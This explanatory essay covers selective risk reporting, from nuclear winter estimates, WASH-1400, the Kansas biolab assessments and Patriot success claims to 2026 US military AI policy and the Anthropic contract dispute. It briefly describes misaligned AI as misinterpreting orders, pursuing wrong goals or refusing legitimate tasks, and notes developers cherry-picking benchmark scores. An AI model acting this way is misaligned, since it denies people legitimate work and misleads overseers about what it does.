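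Three months later Weinberger's reply to Congress came close to fitting this description. He accused Soviet researchers of borrowing only the worst cases and saw no sign that Moscow treated the issue as more than a chance for propaganda. Much of that criticism was justified. But the Soviet government exaggerated the finding, the Pentagon stressed its uncertainty, and neither side gave up a weapon because of the finding. Each could also cite the other's inaction to justify its own.

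### Smoke and policy since 2025

The American government continued to consider the effects of nuclear war. An interagency study from 1988, since published by the National Security Archive, projected severe disruption of food production and distribution. The basic dispute over smoke remains unresolved, however. Congress asked for a new assessment in the defence authorisation act for the 2021 fiscal year, which led to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025).

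The committee reviewed existing research but ran no models itself. It set out four war scenarios for future modellers to use, involving 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than the world now has, and some had assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal. The committee thought a country was more likely to fire about half.

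Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns what happens between the explosion and the stratosphere. A rough way to set it out is

S = A × F × b × e × h,

where S is the soot that reaches the stratosphere, A the area burned, F the fuel on each square metre, b the share of it that burns, e the soot from each kilogram and h the share that rises high enough and escapes the rain. Suppose each of the five could be wrong by a factor of two. If every error ran the same way, S would be wrong by a factor of 32. Independent errors partly cancel, and the typical result would be nearer a factor of five (2 to the power √5), which is still enough to turn a dark sky into a hazy one.

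Scientists can dispute each term. The fires of the 1940s may be poor guides to modern cities, which have different materials and stricter fire codes. Nobody knows how well a city burns after a blast has reduced it to rubble, since the blast puts out some flames but leaves smouldering debris that can start others. Many studies assumed the height at which smoke entered the atmosphere, and the committee asked modellers to try a range of heights. It also recommended that government agencies support projects to compare the models. The atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon, a co-author, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2026 that the work had made her realise how much depends on rising smoke and on the fuel where weapons explode.

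NNSA sponsored the study, and two features could look convenient for a weapons agency. The committee's task excluded radioactive fallout, which Solomon regards as a major limitation. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* also reports that the committee, when presenting its work, urged researchers to concentrate less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes". Neither feature is good evidence of bias, because smaller arsenals justify smaller scenarios and the committee listed unknowns that could push the results either way. But anyone who uses the study to judge the total harm of a nuclear war has to add the harm from fallout. Planners also cannot ignore the worst cases merely because they are improbable, since an unlikely extreme can account for much of the expected harm, as it does in insurance.

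Scientists remain far apart on how nuclear war would affect the climate. Ross (2025) called them "divided" in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, an article for the Arms Control Association. Toon, one of the TTAPS scientists, and the climatologist Alan Robock published a book in 2025 that compares the effects of a nuclear war to those of the asteroid strike that killed the dinosaurs. An independent panel appointed under a United Nations mandate is due to report to the General Assembly in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war. In an article for Common Dreams, supporters of the panel's study pointed to new research on fallout as well as on smoke.

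Research on smaller nuclear wars has revived an old worry. In 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists asked whether scenarios that stop short of a nuclear winter make the use of nuclear weapons more likely. GAO recorded a similar fear forty years earlier, when some analysts imagined an attacker who stayed just below the nuclear winter threshold and relied on the victim's fear of crossing it. A military planner could accept the new science in full and present it as proof that a limited nuclear war is safe for the climate. To support that claim, the planner would have to predict how much soot an attack would put into the stratosphere and whether the war would grow, and the 2025 committee found no reliable way to predict either.

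## Reassuring summaries, revised numbers and counts of success

The committee that studied nuclear smoke in 2025 presented four scenarios and a list of unknowns. Officials who have to defend a programme usually want one figure, but reducing a long assessment to one figure loses a lot of information. Suppose one factory kills one person every year, and another kills 10,000 people in a single day once every 10,000 years. Both have an expected toll of one death a year, but few people would find them equally acceptable. A single figure also leaves out how wrong it might be, which kinds of harm were counted, and which assumptions affected it most.

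### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, began a study of how likely a serious reactor accident was and what its effects would be. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The commission told Congress that it wanted to use the results to advise on extending the Price-Anderson Act, the law that limits what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident. The work took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a new agency that had by then taken over as regulator, published the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known by its document number, WASH-1400.

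A government study in 1957 had estimated an upper limit for the harm from a large accident but gave no probability, because nobody then thought it possible to calculate one. Rasmussen's team worked from the failures of individual parts, since no American commercial reactor of the type they were studying had ever melted its core and they had no such accidents to count.

An event tree begins with one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and follows the consequences forward. The path splits at each point where a safeguard could work or fail, such as the emergency cooling or the containment building. A fault tree begins with a failed system and traces back to the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could have caused the failure. Analysts can use records of how often pumps and valves break down to estimate the chance of something that has never happened.

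Suppose (with invented numbers) that a reactor's main pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation, and that either of two emergency pumps can then cool the core. Each pump fails to start 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000, and the core melts once in 10 million years. Now suppose that 1 time in 1,000 both pumps fail from a single cause, such as a fire or a technician who sets them wrongly. The core then melts about once in 900,000 years, eleven times as often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it can affect the risk more than the reliability of the individual pumps does.

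The team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. That made it 1 in 200 per year across the 100 reactors that planners expected by about 1980. At that rate, the chance of at least one core melt in thirty years would be about 14 per cent (1 − 0.995³⁰ ≈ 0.14). The team thought the most likely kind of core melt would kill nobody.

The executive summary gave the core-melt figure only after a series of more comforting comparisons. It estimated that fires, air crashes, earthquakes and other non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill large numbers of people. It put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at 1 in a million a year across all 100 reactors, and said a meteor was equally likely to strike an American population centre and kill 1,000. For a person living near a reactor, it put the chance of dying in an accident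 there at 1 in 5 billion a year, compared with 1 in 4,000 for dying in a car accident.

These comparisons counted only deaths soon after an accident. A footnote explained that nobody had figures for the long-term effects of non-nuclear accidents, so the team had counted only early deaths for both kinds. Applying the same rule to both favoured reactors, because many of the deaths radiation causes are from cancers that appear years later. The summary estimated that an accident with a chance of 1 in a million per reactor per year would cause about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, which comes to several thousand. The main charts would show an accident of that probability as causing fewer than ten deaths. The summary correctly noted that 170 cancers a year would be hard to detect among the 17,000 expected anyway in the exposed population, but an estimate of harm should still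 include deaths that statisticians cannot detect.

The charts also placed a calculated risk beside observed ones. By 1978 large commercial reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years without a core melt. If the true chance were 1 in 100 per reactor per year, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no core melts in that time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so experience alone could rule out only rates of about that level or higher. The study's estimate was 200 times lower, and only its fault and event trees supported a figure that low.

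### The Lewis review

Congressman Morris Udall complained to the regulator about the study, particularly its summary. In July 1977 the regulator appointed a review group, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, that included past critics and defenders of the study and people who had taken no part in the argument. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the study a "conscientious and honest effort" and judged its basic method sound.

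The reviewers could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had given too little weight to common-cause failures, and the reviewers did not believe that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added as little to the risk as the study claimed. Other errors overstated the risk. The team had often used the cautious assumptions that regulators prefer, and had given no credit for operators who improvise in an emergency, as they did during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. The reviewers were sure only that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, which it had put at a factor of five either way for probabilities. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

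A wider range might hardly have changed the study's message about early deaths. If the figure of 1 in 5 billion were a thousand times too low, the true risk would be 1 in 5 million, still much smaller than the risk from cars. But this argument does not cover the cancers that the comparison left out, and it assumes that the error is no larger than a factor of a thousand. The reviewers said they could not estimate its size. One of them was Frank von Hippel, who decades later questioned the plan for 80 plutonium pits a year. In a footnote he doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience.

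The reviewers were harshest about the executive summary, the only part that most politicians and members of the public read. They called it "a poor description of the contents of the report", because it did not convey how bad an accident could be or how uncertain the probabilities were. Lewis told the regulator that it was not really a summary. He thought it was written as a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, and that it should not have been made part of the report.

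That is good evidence of selective description, though a careful reader could have found in the summary most of what its headline comparisons left out. The summary printed the error factors in notes under the charts, tabulated the delayed cancers and said that the study had made no judgement about what level of risk was acceptable. The press release disclosed less. It repeated the figures of 10,000 and 5 billion, quoted the regulator's chairman calling the study "a soundly based and impressive work", and said that the team had carefully considered more than 1,800 pages of comments. The reviewers found that the team had evaded or ignored some cogent criticisms, and that the report was so hard to follow that outsiders struggled to check it.

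The regulator's staff had an excuse for some of this. According to Lewis and colleagues, a "peer comment" on reactor safety had come to mean anything that anyone wrote to anybody, so serious criticism got lost among the rest. Part of the staff had developed what the reviewers called a "siege mentality" and defended even an indefensible calculation. People under constant attack may well stop distinguishing good objections from bad ones without deciding to mislead anybody.

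### Withdrawing the summary and keeping the method

In January 1979 the regulator accepted the findings. Its new chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent three congressional committees a policy statement in which the regulator withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the study's figure for the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable. Staff had to send the Lewis report to everyone known to have received the original study, and stop distributing the summary without that report.

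The regulator kept the method. Hendrie enclosed instructions allowing staff to use the trees to compare accident sequences or alternative designs, provided they took account of the criticisms. Such comparisons are often more trustworthy than estimates of total risk. If analysts think every pump is ten times more reliable than it is, their risk estimates for two similar designs will both be far too low, but the ratio between them may be about right. Errors do not cancel in this way when the things compared are very different, such as reactors and meteors.

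The trees had already proved useful in this way. Analysts had used them to find that a weakness in the check valves (which let water flow in only one direction) was the largest contributor to the chance of a core melt in one type of reactor, and engineers had dealt with it in the plants concerned. The trees had also shown that small leaks and human errors contributed heavily to the risk, whereas safety research had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. Lewis and colleagues complained that the regulator had not changed its priorities to match. In March 1979, ten weeks after the policy statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

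The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now describes the 1975 study as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, and the technique plays a major part in how it regulates reactors. The public argument in 1975 was about the study's estimate of total risk, which was its least reliable result.

### Two estimates for a laboratory in Kansas

Two assessments of the same laboratory, finished twenty months apart, gave chances of a pathogen escaping that differed by a factor of more than 600. The Department of Homeland Security wanted to replace an ageing animal disease centre on Plum Island, New York, with a National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas. Scientists there would study foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads rapidly among cattle and pigs, as well as viruses such as Nipah that can kill people. Manhattan had the veterinary expertise of Kansas State University, but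 it also had feedlots and cattle markets from which infected animals could be shipped all over the country.

The department chose Manhattan in a selection process that ran from 2006 to 2009. GAO questioned the department's analysis of how an escaped virus would spread, and Congress withheld construction money until the department had assessed the risks at that site and the National Research Council had reviewed the assessment.

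The department finished its assessment in June 2010 and told the reviewers that the laboratory posed an "extremely low risk" relative to the greater risk of the disease arriving from somewhere else. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010) rejected this claim because the department had not estimated the risk from elsewhere and so could not compare the two. The department had also failed to add up its own figures, which implied a nearly 70 per cent chance that an escaped virus would cause an infection during the laboratory's expected fifty-year life, with an economic cost of $9 billion to $50 billion.

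The change from "extremely low" to 70 per cent required no new evidence. A chance of about 2.4 per cent a year sounds modest, but over fifty years it amounts to 70 per cent (1 − 0.976⁵⁰ ≈ 0.70). The reviewers suspected that even this was too low. The assessment had left out the cleaning of animal pens, for example, which throws virus into the air. It had also assumed that officials could find and slaughter between 120 and 720 infected herds a day after an escape.

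Congress ordered a second assessment and a second review. The department delivered the new version in February 2012.

| | 2010 assessment | 2012 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Building design | 15 per cent complete | 65 per cent complete |
| Chance over 50 years | Nearly 70 per cent | 0.11 per cent |
| Equivalent chance per year | About 1 in 42 | 1 in 46,000 |
| Most likely cause | Human error | Earthquakes and tornadoes |
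| Reviewers' verdict | "not entirely adequate or valid" | "technically inadequate in critical respects" |

The two headline figures measure slightly different things. The first is the chance of a release that leads to an outbreak, based on the two riskiest routes, which were contaminated objects and workers without respiratory protection. The second is the chance of any accidental release of the virus, based on 142 possible events. A release may not infect an animal, so one would expect the second figure to be higher.

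Some of the fall in estimated risk may have come from a better building design. The reviewers in 2010 had objected that the designers left out back-up air filters to save money. The Department of Homeland Security later reported that the new design had fully redundant systems for exhaust air and waste, and that the containment areas could withstand a tornado to a standard like the nuclear industry's. It attributed the low risk to these changes and to better plans for running the laboratory and responding to an escape.

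The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) agreed that the design appeared sound and that improvements might explain some of the reduction. But its committee found it unclear whether the analysts had included those improvements in their calculations. The analysts had not accounted for the building's new resistance to tornadoes, so that change cannot explain why the estimate fell.

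The committee thought doubtful assumptions had lowered the estimate. For at least one escape route, the analysts assumed, with little justification, that workers in Kansas would make several times fewer mistakes than similarly skilled people in similar laboratories. They treated all failures as independent, the same error that made two emergency pumps look so reliable in the reactor example. They sometimes chose the input that produced the lowest risk, although other data pointed to a higher one. They described their values as conservative, which in risk assessment means erring on the side of caution.

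Errors like these multiply, as they do in estimates of soot from burning cities. The yearly chance fell by a factor of about 1,100 between the two assessments, and three tenfold errors would account for nearly all of that drop. The committee did not establish that such errors caused it, and it offered no estimate of its own.

The 2012 assessment found earthquakes and tornadoes about 20 times more likely to cause a release than the laboratory's own operations. Since the chance of a release from all causes was 1 in 46,000 a year, the chance from operations must have been about 1 in a million. At that rate, staff would handle infected cattle for roughly a million years between accidental releases. The committee remarked that such "vanishingly small" estimates were out of line with most complex modern industrial systems.

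There is evidence against deliberate bias too. The analysts exaggerated the danger from natural hazards, which a sponsor trying to make the building look safe would hardly have wanted. They used a measure of earthquake shaking that is wrong for low buildings and may have made damaging shaking look 20 times more likely than it was. They also assumed that any wind above a certain speed would release all the available virus. Carelessness or haste explains errors in both directions better than deliberate bias does. But the National Research Council also found that most of the problems led the analysts to understate the risk, and that they had ranked the dangers in the wrong order. A manager who believed the ranking would have spent money on stronger walls when it might have done more good if spent on staff training.

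The Department of Homeland Security's description of the second review was clearly selective. On its public page about the project, the department reported that the reviewers had found a substantial improvement and had affirmed the design. The only criticism it mentioned was that they had raised questions about the assumptions used to capture uncertainty. It left out their conclusion that the assessment was an "insufficient basis on which to judge the risks" of the laboratory. The reviewers had been careful to say that a poor assessment did not imply a poor design.

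The department then asked the National Research Council to study whether the country needed such a laboratory, but told it to consider only the Manhattan site. Both earlier committees had supported the case for such a laboratory, so the project's survival was not surprising. The government held an opening ceremony in Kansas in May 2023.

### Quoting the lowest of several estimates

An analyst who repeatedly picks the lowest available input can badly understate a risk, even if every input came from honest work. So can an official who quotes only the smallest of several estimates of the overall risk.

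Suppose that five teams independently estimate a risk whose true value is R. Each team is as likely to be too high as too low, and 90 per cent of the time its answer lies between R/10 and 10R. It is easiest to work with logarithms, in which ten times too high and ten times too low are errors of equal size, +1 and −1. If these errors follow the normal bell curve, 90 per cent of them lie within 1.645 standard deviations of zero. One standard deviation is therefore

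σ = 1/1.645 ≈ 0.61.

Statistical tables show that the lowest of five independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.163 standard deviations below the middle. The typical lowest estimate is then

R × 10^(−1.163 × 0.61) ≈ R × 10^(−0.71) ≈ R/5.

The official who quotes the lowest of the five estimates understates the risk by a factor of about five. That factor is a geometric average, and the error in any one case may be much larger or smaller. The lowest estimate will be below the true risk 31 times out of 32, because it is too high only if all five are.

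The factor grows with the number of estimates, from about 2.2 with two to 5.1 with five and 8.6 with ten. If the lowest of five estimates is chosen for each of three inputs that the analysts then multiply together, the result is about 130 times too low (5.1³).

Real teams usually share some data and methods, so their errors are similar and there is less to gain from choosing among their estimates. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the factor for five estimates falls from five to about three. The teams also risk all being wrong in the same way, which choosing among their estimates cannot correct. The calculation also assumes that all the estimates are equally good. An official who quotes the lowest estimate because that team had the best data may be right to do so, if the choice passes the symmetry check.

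An opponent who quotes only the highest of the five estimates exaggerates by the same factor of five. The middle estimate isn't skewed in either direction. A regulator may still plan for the highest because it fears a missed danger more than a false alarm, and this misleads nobody if it explains the choice. The harm comes from not telling readers about the other estimates. Readers can roughly correct a figure if they know it is the lowest of five, but have no reason to if it is the only one they see. AI developers can also choose which figure to report, because a model's scores vary with the test set-up.

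### What counted as a Patriot success

The American army's claims for the Patriot missile in the Gulf War of 1991 depended on the meaning of "intercept". Iraq fired modified Scud missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel, and crews there launched Patriots against them. The Patriot was designed to shoot down aircraft and had only recently been adapted for use against missiles. On 15 February President George Bush visited the Raytheon factory that made Patriots and told workers that the missiles had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds they had engaged, or 98 per cent. After the war the army claimed success in about 80 per cent of engagements in Saudi Arabia and 50 per cent in Israel. By April 1992 it had lowered these figures to about 70 and 40 per cent.

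An army general later told Congress, in defence of Bush's statement, that a Patriot "intercepted" a Scud if the two crossed paths in the sky. By that definition, a Patriot could intercept a Scud without damaging it. The physicist Peter Zimmerman also defended the Patriot in testimony to Congress in 1992. He defined success as destroying a Scud or deflecting it to an unpopulated area, and distinguished this from accuracy, the share of Patriots fired that hit something.

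A hypothetical attack shows how much the definition of success matters. Ten Scuds arrive, and the crews fire 24 Patriots at eight of them. A Patriot explodes near each of the eight. The explosions destroy two warheads, push two more into open desert, and leave the other four to land where they were headed.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Scuds intercepted, of those engaged | 8 of 8, or 100 per cent |
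| Scuds destroyed or deflected, of those engaged | 4 of 8, or 50 per cent |
| Warheads destroyed, of Scuds engaged | 2 of 8, or 25 per cent |
| Warheads destroyed, of all Scuds fired | 2 of 10, or 20 per cent |
| Warheads destroyed, of Patriots fired | 2 of 24, or 8 per cent |

Every row is accurate, but none is the right measure for all purposes. Deflecting a Scud may be enough to protect an isolated airbase, but in a large city the missile may hit a different street. Rates based on engagements also exclude the Scuds that no Patriot engaged. On 25 February a Scud hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. An error in the Patriot's clock had made its radar search the wrong patch of sky, so the battery never fired. That failure, the deadliest of the war, would not lower a success rate per engagement.

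Theodore Postol, the physicist whose work on mass fires Eden had relied on, disputed the army's figures in the journal *International Security* in the winter of 1991–92. He argued that the damage from each Scud that fell on Israel had increased after Patriots began to defend its cities. This evidence was suggestive but not conclusive, because the damage depended heavily on where each missile landed. He and his colleague George Lewis then studied television footage of the engagements. In April 1992 Postol told Congress that Patriot's success rate was probably below 10 per cent and might be zero.

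Zimmerman and Raytheon objected that news cameras were too slow to measure how close the missiles came. An ordinary American television camera recorded 30 frames a second. If a Patriot and a Scud approached each other at about 3 kilometres a second, they would together cover 100 metres between frames, so a hit could look like a miss. The objection is sound for the moment when the missiles met. It is weaker where the footage showed a Scud warhead continuing to the ground and exploding, because an ordinary camera could record that. But the films covered only some of the engagements, so they could not give a reliable success rate for the whole war.

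GAO graded the army's evidence and did not calculate its own success rate. It reported in *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) that in about 25 per cent of engagements, the army had high confidence that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead. Only about 9 per cent of engagements had the strongest kind of support, such as a disabled Scud with holes made by Patriot fragments, or radar data showing debris in the air after the Patriot exploded. In the other high-confidence engagements, radar showed that a Patriot had come close to a Scud, but not that it had come close enough to destroy it.

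The records were poor because commanders had not attached portable data recorders to the Patriots, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down during an attack. Their decision to put defence ahead of research was understandable, but the army had less excuse for announcing high success rates without the records to support them. The shortage of evidence did not prove Postol right either. GAO found that nobody could say conclusively how well the Patriot had performed, and anyone who quotes 9 per cent as its success rate is counting every unproven engagement as a miss.

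## Military AI and the argument that delay is the greater risk

The commanders who left data recorders off their Patriots weighed the risk of a failure in battle against the need for evidence. The sponsor of a new weapon can make a similar comparison to justify fielding it before testing is finished. The sponsor concedes that the weapon may fail but argues that waiting is more dangerous, perhaps because a rival will field one first. The sponsor does not need to dispute the testers' findings, because even a serious fault can look acceptable beside a large enough risk of delay.

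### Comparing early failure with delay

In its simplest form, the comparison tells a sponsor to wait if

p₁ × L₁ > p₂ × L₂,

where p₁ is the chance that a system fielded early will fail badly and L₁ is the loss if it does, while p₂ is the chance that waiting will cause harm and L₂ is the loss in that case.

Suppose a navy has software for spotting incoming missiles and could spend another year testing it. The numbers here are invented, and losses are in arbitrary units. If the navy fields the software now, there is a 5 per cent chance of a failure that would cause a loss of 100. If it waits, there is a 10 per cent chance that an enemy will attack ships that lack the software, causing a loss of 40. The expected loss is 5 for fielding now and 4 for waiting, so the navy should wait. But if the chance of an attack is 15 per cent, the expected loss from waiting rises to 6, and the navy should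 field the software now. The better choice changes when the chance of an attack passes 12.5 per cent, and intelligence agencies can rarely estimate a rival's behaviour that precisely, as the missile gap showed.

The simple version overstates the case for waiting, because it assumes that a year of tests would remove the danger completely. If the tests only cut the chance of failure from 5 to 2 per cent, they would prevent an expected loss of 3, less than the 4 that waiting would add. The simple version can also overstate the case for fielding at once, because it leaves out shorter tests. One month of testing might cut the chance of failure to 3 per cent and add only a 1 per cent chance of an attack on unprotected ships. The total expected loss would then be 3.4, compared with 5 for fielding at once and 6 for waiting a year.

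If a navy hurries software into service to keep an enemy from gaining an advantage, and the software then shuts down in battle, the enemy may gain that advantage anyway.

The argument that delay is the greater risk is logically valid, and patients rely on it when they take an experimental drug for a fatal disease. Whether it justifies a particular programme depends on whether anyone has estimated the risks of delay and of going ahead with similar care.

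### The January 2026 memorandum

The US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, based its AI policy on this argument. On 9 January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, set out the strategy in a memorandum to senior officials and commanders (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He said the department had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model does what people intend. A poorly aligned model might misinterpret an order, pursue the wrong goal or refuse a legitimate task.

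Hegseth did not estimate either risk. His evidence was mostly about American strengths, such as computing power, private capital and data from two decades of military operations. He wrote that the United States already had a lead and must build on it. A country that is ahead usually has more time for testing than one that is behind, although its lead can shrink. He did not name a rival country or describe what any rival had fielded. A classified annex on some special projects may contain more, but readers cannot check his comparison of the two risks from the public text.

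Hegseth also told officials to approach "risk tradeoffs" and other "subjective questions" as if the country were at war. In terms of the formula, that instruction sets the harm from delay at its wartime level whatever the actual threat. He had a reasonable case, because a weapon that is ready only after a war has started may be too late to help. The United States was at war with Iran within about two months. The war strengthened the case for hurrying systems that troops could use in it, but gave weaker support for haste in a technological race expected to last for years.

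The instruction applied to very different projects. One of the seven that Hegseth listed would give three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. Another would develop AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, for work ranging from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. A chatbot that garbles a travel form does little harm, and the department could sensibly release it early and fix it later. The same error rate in choosing targets could kill people, so whether delay is the greater risk depends on the project.

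The memorandum is unclear about how much testing should remain. Hegseth ordered officials to eliminate "blockers to" a list of activities that included testing and certification, which literally means removing obstacles to testing. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw testing as one of the obstacles. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The board could therefore waive tests that the department had imposed on itself, but not those that Congress has ordered.

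Hegseth also wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. Project leaders would report each month on how quickly they were deploying systems, and other measures would track how much people used the systems and how the systems affected missions. He did not ask for a count of failures, although the measure of effects on missions could include one. Without that count, officials would learn much less about the risk they had accepted by deploying quickly than about delays.

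Some of the changes could speed up work without making it less safe. The memorandum encouraged parts of the department to accept security approvals that other parts had already given, and repeating an identical check adds little. Hegseth also wanted feedback from users within days, which can reveal faults that laboratory tests would miss. But when a system is tested through use, its faults can harm users and other people.

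### Less time and fewer people for testing

The Air Force and Space Force repeated much of this approach in a strategy cleared for publication in April. The Department of the Air Force (2026) announced that its Data and AI Board would move from "a posture of risk management to a mandate of aggressive barrier removal". Testers were to work "at the speed of war" and produce "sufficient evidence for a rapid fielding decision". Testers should stop when further results could not change the decision, but this wording implies that the decision will be to field the system. Evidence is sufficient only if it could also lead officials to keep a system out of service, and the strategy gives no failure rate at which they would do so.

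The strategy also softened the January policy. It did not repeat the claim that delay is the greater risk, and it called for safety and trustworthiness in proportion to the risk of the mission. Systems would need fallbacks, and testing would continue after fielding. The service promised to meet all its legal duties, but most of the laws it gave as examples concern information technology, privacy and records, and none specifies how often a targeting aid may be wrong.

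Hegseth had already cut the Pentagon's main independent check on weapons testing. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee and report on tests under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that no law required, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

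The clearest effect of the cut is that about half as many people are available to oversee the tests. This does not prove that any weapon has become less safe, because the military services run most tests themselves and some of the office's work may have been redundant. But a smaller office is less likely to notice a failure, so a lack of bad news since the cut would be weak evidence that it did no harm. The office also helps to estimate p₁ in the delay comparison, so reducing its staff makes that number less certain while the department is relying on the claim that the risk of failure is smaller than the risk of delay.

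### Whether an arms race justifies a lower standard

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, had warned of this kind of reasoning in 2025. Their paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argued that AI companies and some AI safety organisations were using talk of a race with China, and of AI causing human extinction, to justify lower safety standards than engineers apply to other dangerous technologies.

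Khlaaf and Myers West take their historical example from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the American atomic bomb and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr accepted that society must trade risks against benefits, but he thought experts in a democracy should measure a risk and leave elected governments and the public to decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 1 death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life, and a lower target of 1 in 100 million. He worked on these limits during the nuclear arms race, so Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that competition with a rival is no reason to do without a risk threshold.

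They argue that no government has set such thresholds for AI, and that developers have filled the gap with looser versions of established methods. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. They complain that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses the term for a process that helps to set the target, when a safety case should show that a system meets a target somebody else has set. They object on similar grounds to general tests of what a model can do. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than declaring vehicles in general to be safe.

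Industrial safety standards show how demanding a numerical threshold can be. On a scale that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce, a protective system at the lowest level may fail up to 1 time in 10 when it is needed. At the highest level, it may fail no more than 1 time in 10,000. If a system passes every trial, the number of trials n needed to rule out a higher failure rate f with 95 per cent confidence is given by

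(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05.

For a rate of 1 in 10, n is about 29 trials. For 1 in 10,000, it is about 30,000, or 1,000 a day if a new model had to enter service within 30 days. A computer can run that many automated trials, but they support the figure only if they are independent and resemble the conditions in which troops will use the system. Realistic exercises with troops are far slower.

Supporters of rapid adoption can reply that going without AI may be worse. The Department of the Air Force warns that some threats are already "too fast, too numerous, and too complex for human operators to manage alone". If a human crew would miss ten incoming missiles in a hundred and software would miss six, a commander may reasonably want the software even though it falls far short of a civil safety standard. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a benchmark because AI systems fail in different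 and less predictable ways. The six missiles might include some that no crew would miss, which is a good reason to look beyond the average but not to ignore what would happen without the software.

Their account of the nuclear age is also somewhat too favourable. Starr's limits were for civil nuclear power, and in the same era a commission promoted the reactors it regulated and war planners left fire out of their calculations. Setting a threshold does not guarantee that anyone will measure the risk honestly.

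AI safety researchers object instead that the paper treats people with opposing aims as one camp. Some developers cite the dangers of AI as a reason to build it first, but many researchers who fear extinction want companies to slow down. General capability tests can also show things that tests of a single use cannot, such as whether a model, wherever it is deployed, could help an attacker break into computer networks. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that capability tests can be useful when combined with systematic safety methods. They are right that such tests cannot show that a model is fit to choose targets.

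Events in 2026 support one part of their argument more than the other. Hegseth used the race to justify accepting more risk, as they had feared, but he showed little interest in the language of AI safety, and headed one passage of his memorandum "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The Pentagon, as the buyer, lowered the standard, and one of the developers objected.

### The designation of Anthropic

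In the same passage, Hegseth ordered that contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use" of the product and gave officials 180 days to add the term. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not accept the term in full. The fullest public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August.

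American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Department of Defense gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn they began negotiating a wider deployment. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

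The department argued that the law should determine how the armed forces use a product they have bought, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Starr's principle partly supports this, because a company can report how often its model fails but has no democratic authority to decide how much failure the country should accept. But the principle does not clearly favour the department, because Congress and the public had not settled the question and Hegseth was trying to settle it through a contract. A seller may also decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe.

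On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a company from sensitive work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats make more sense as bargaining than as assessments of risk, which would be hard to reconcile because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is necessary.

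Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the defence department. Hegseth said he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

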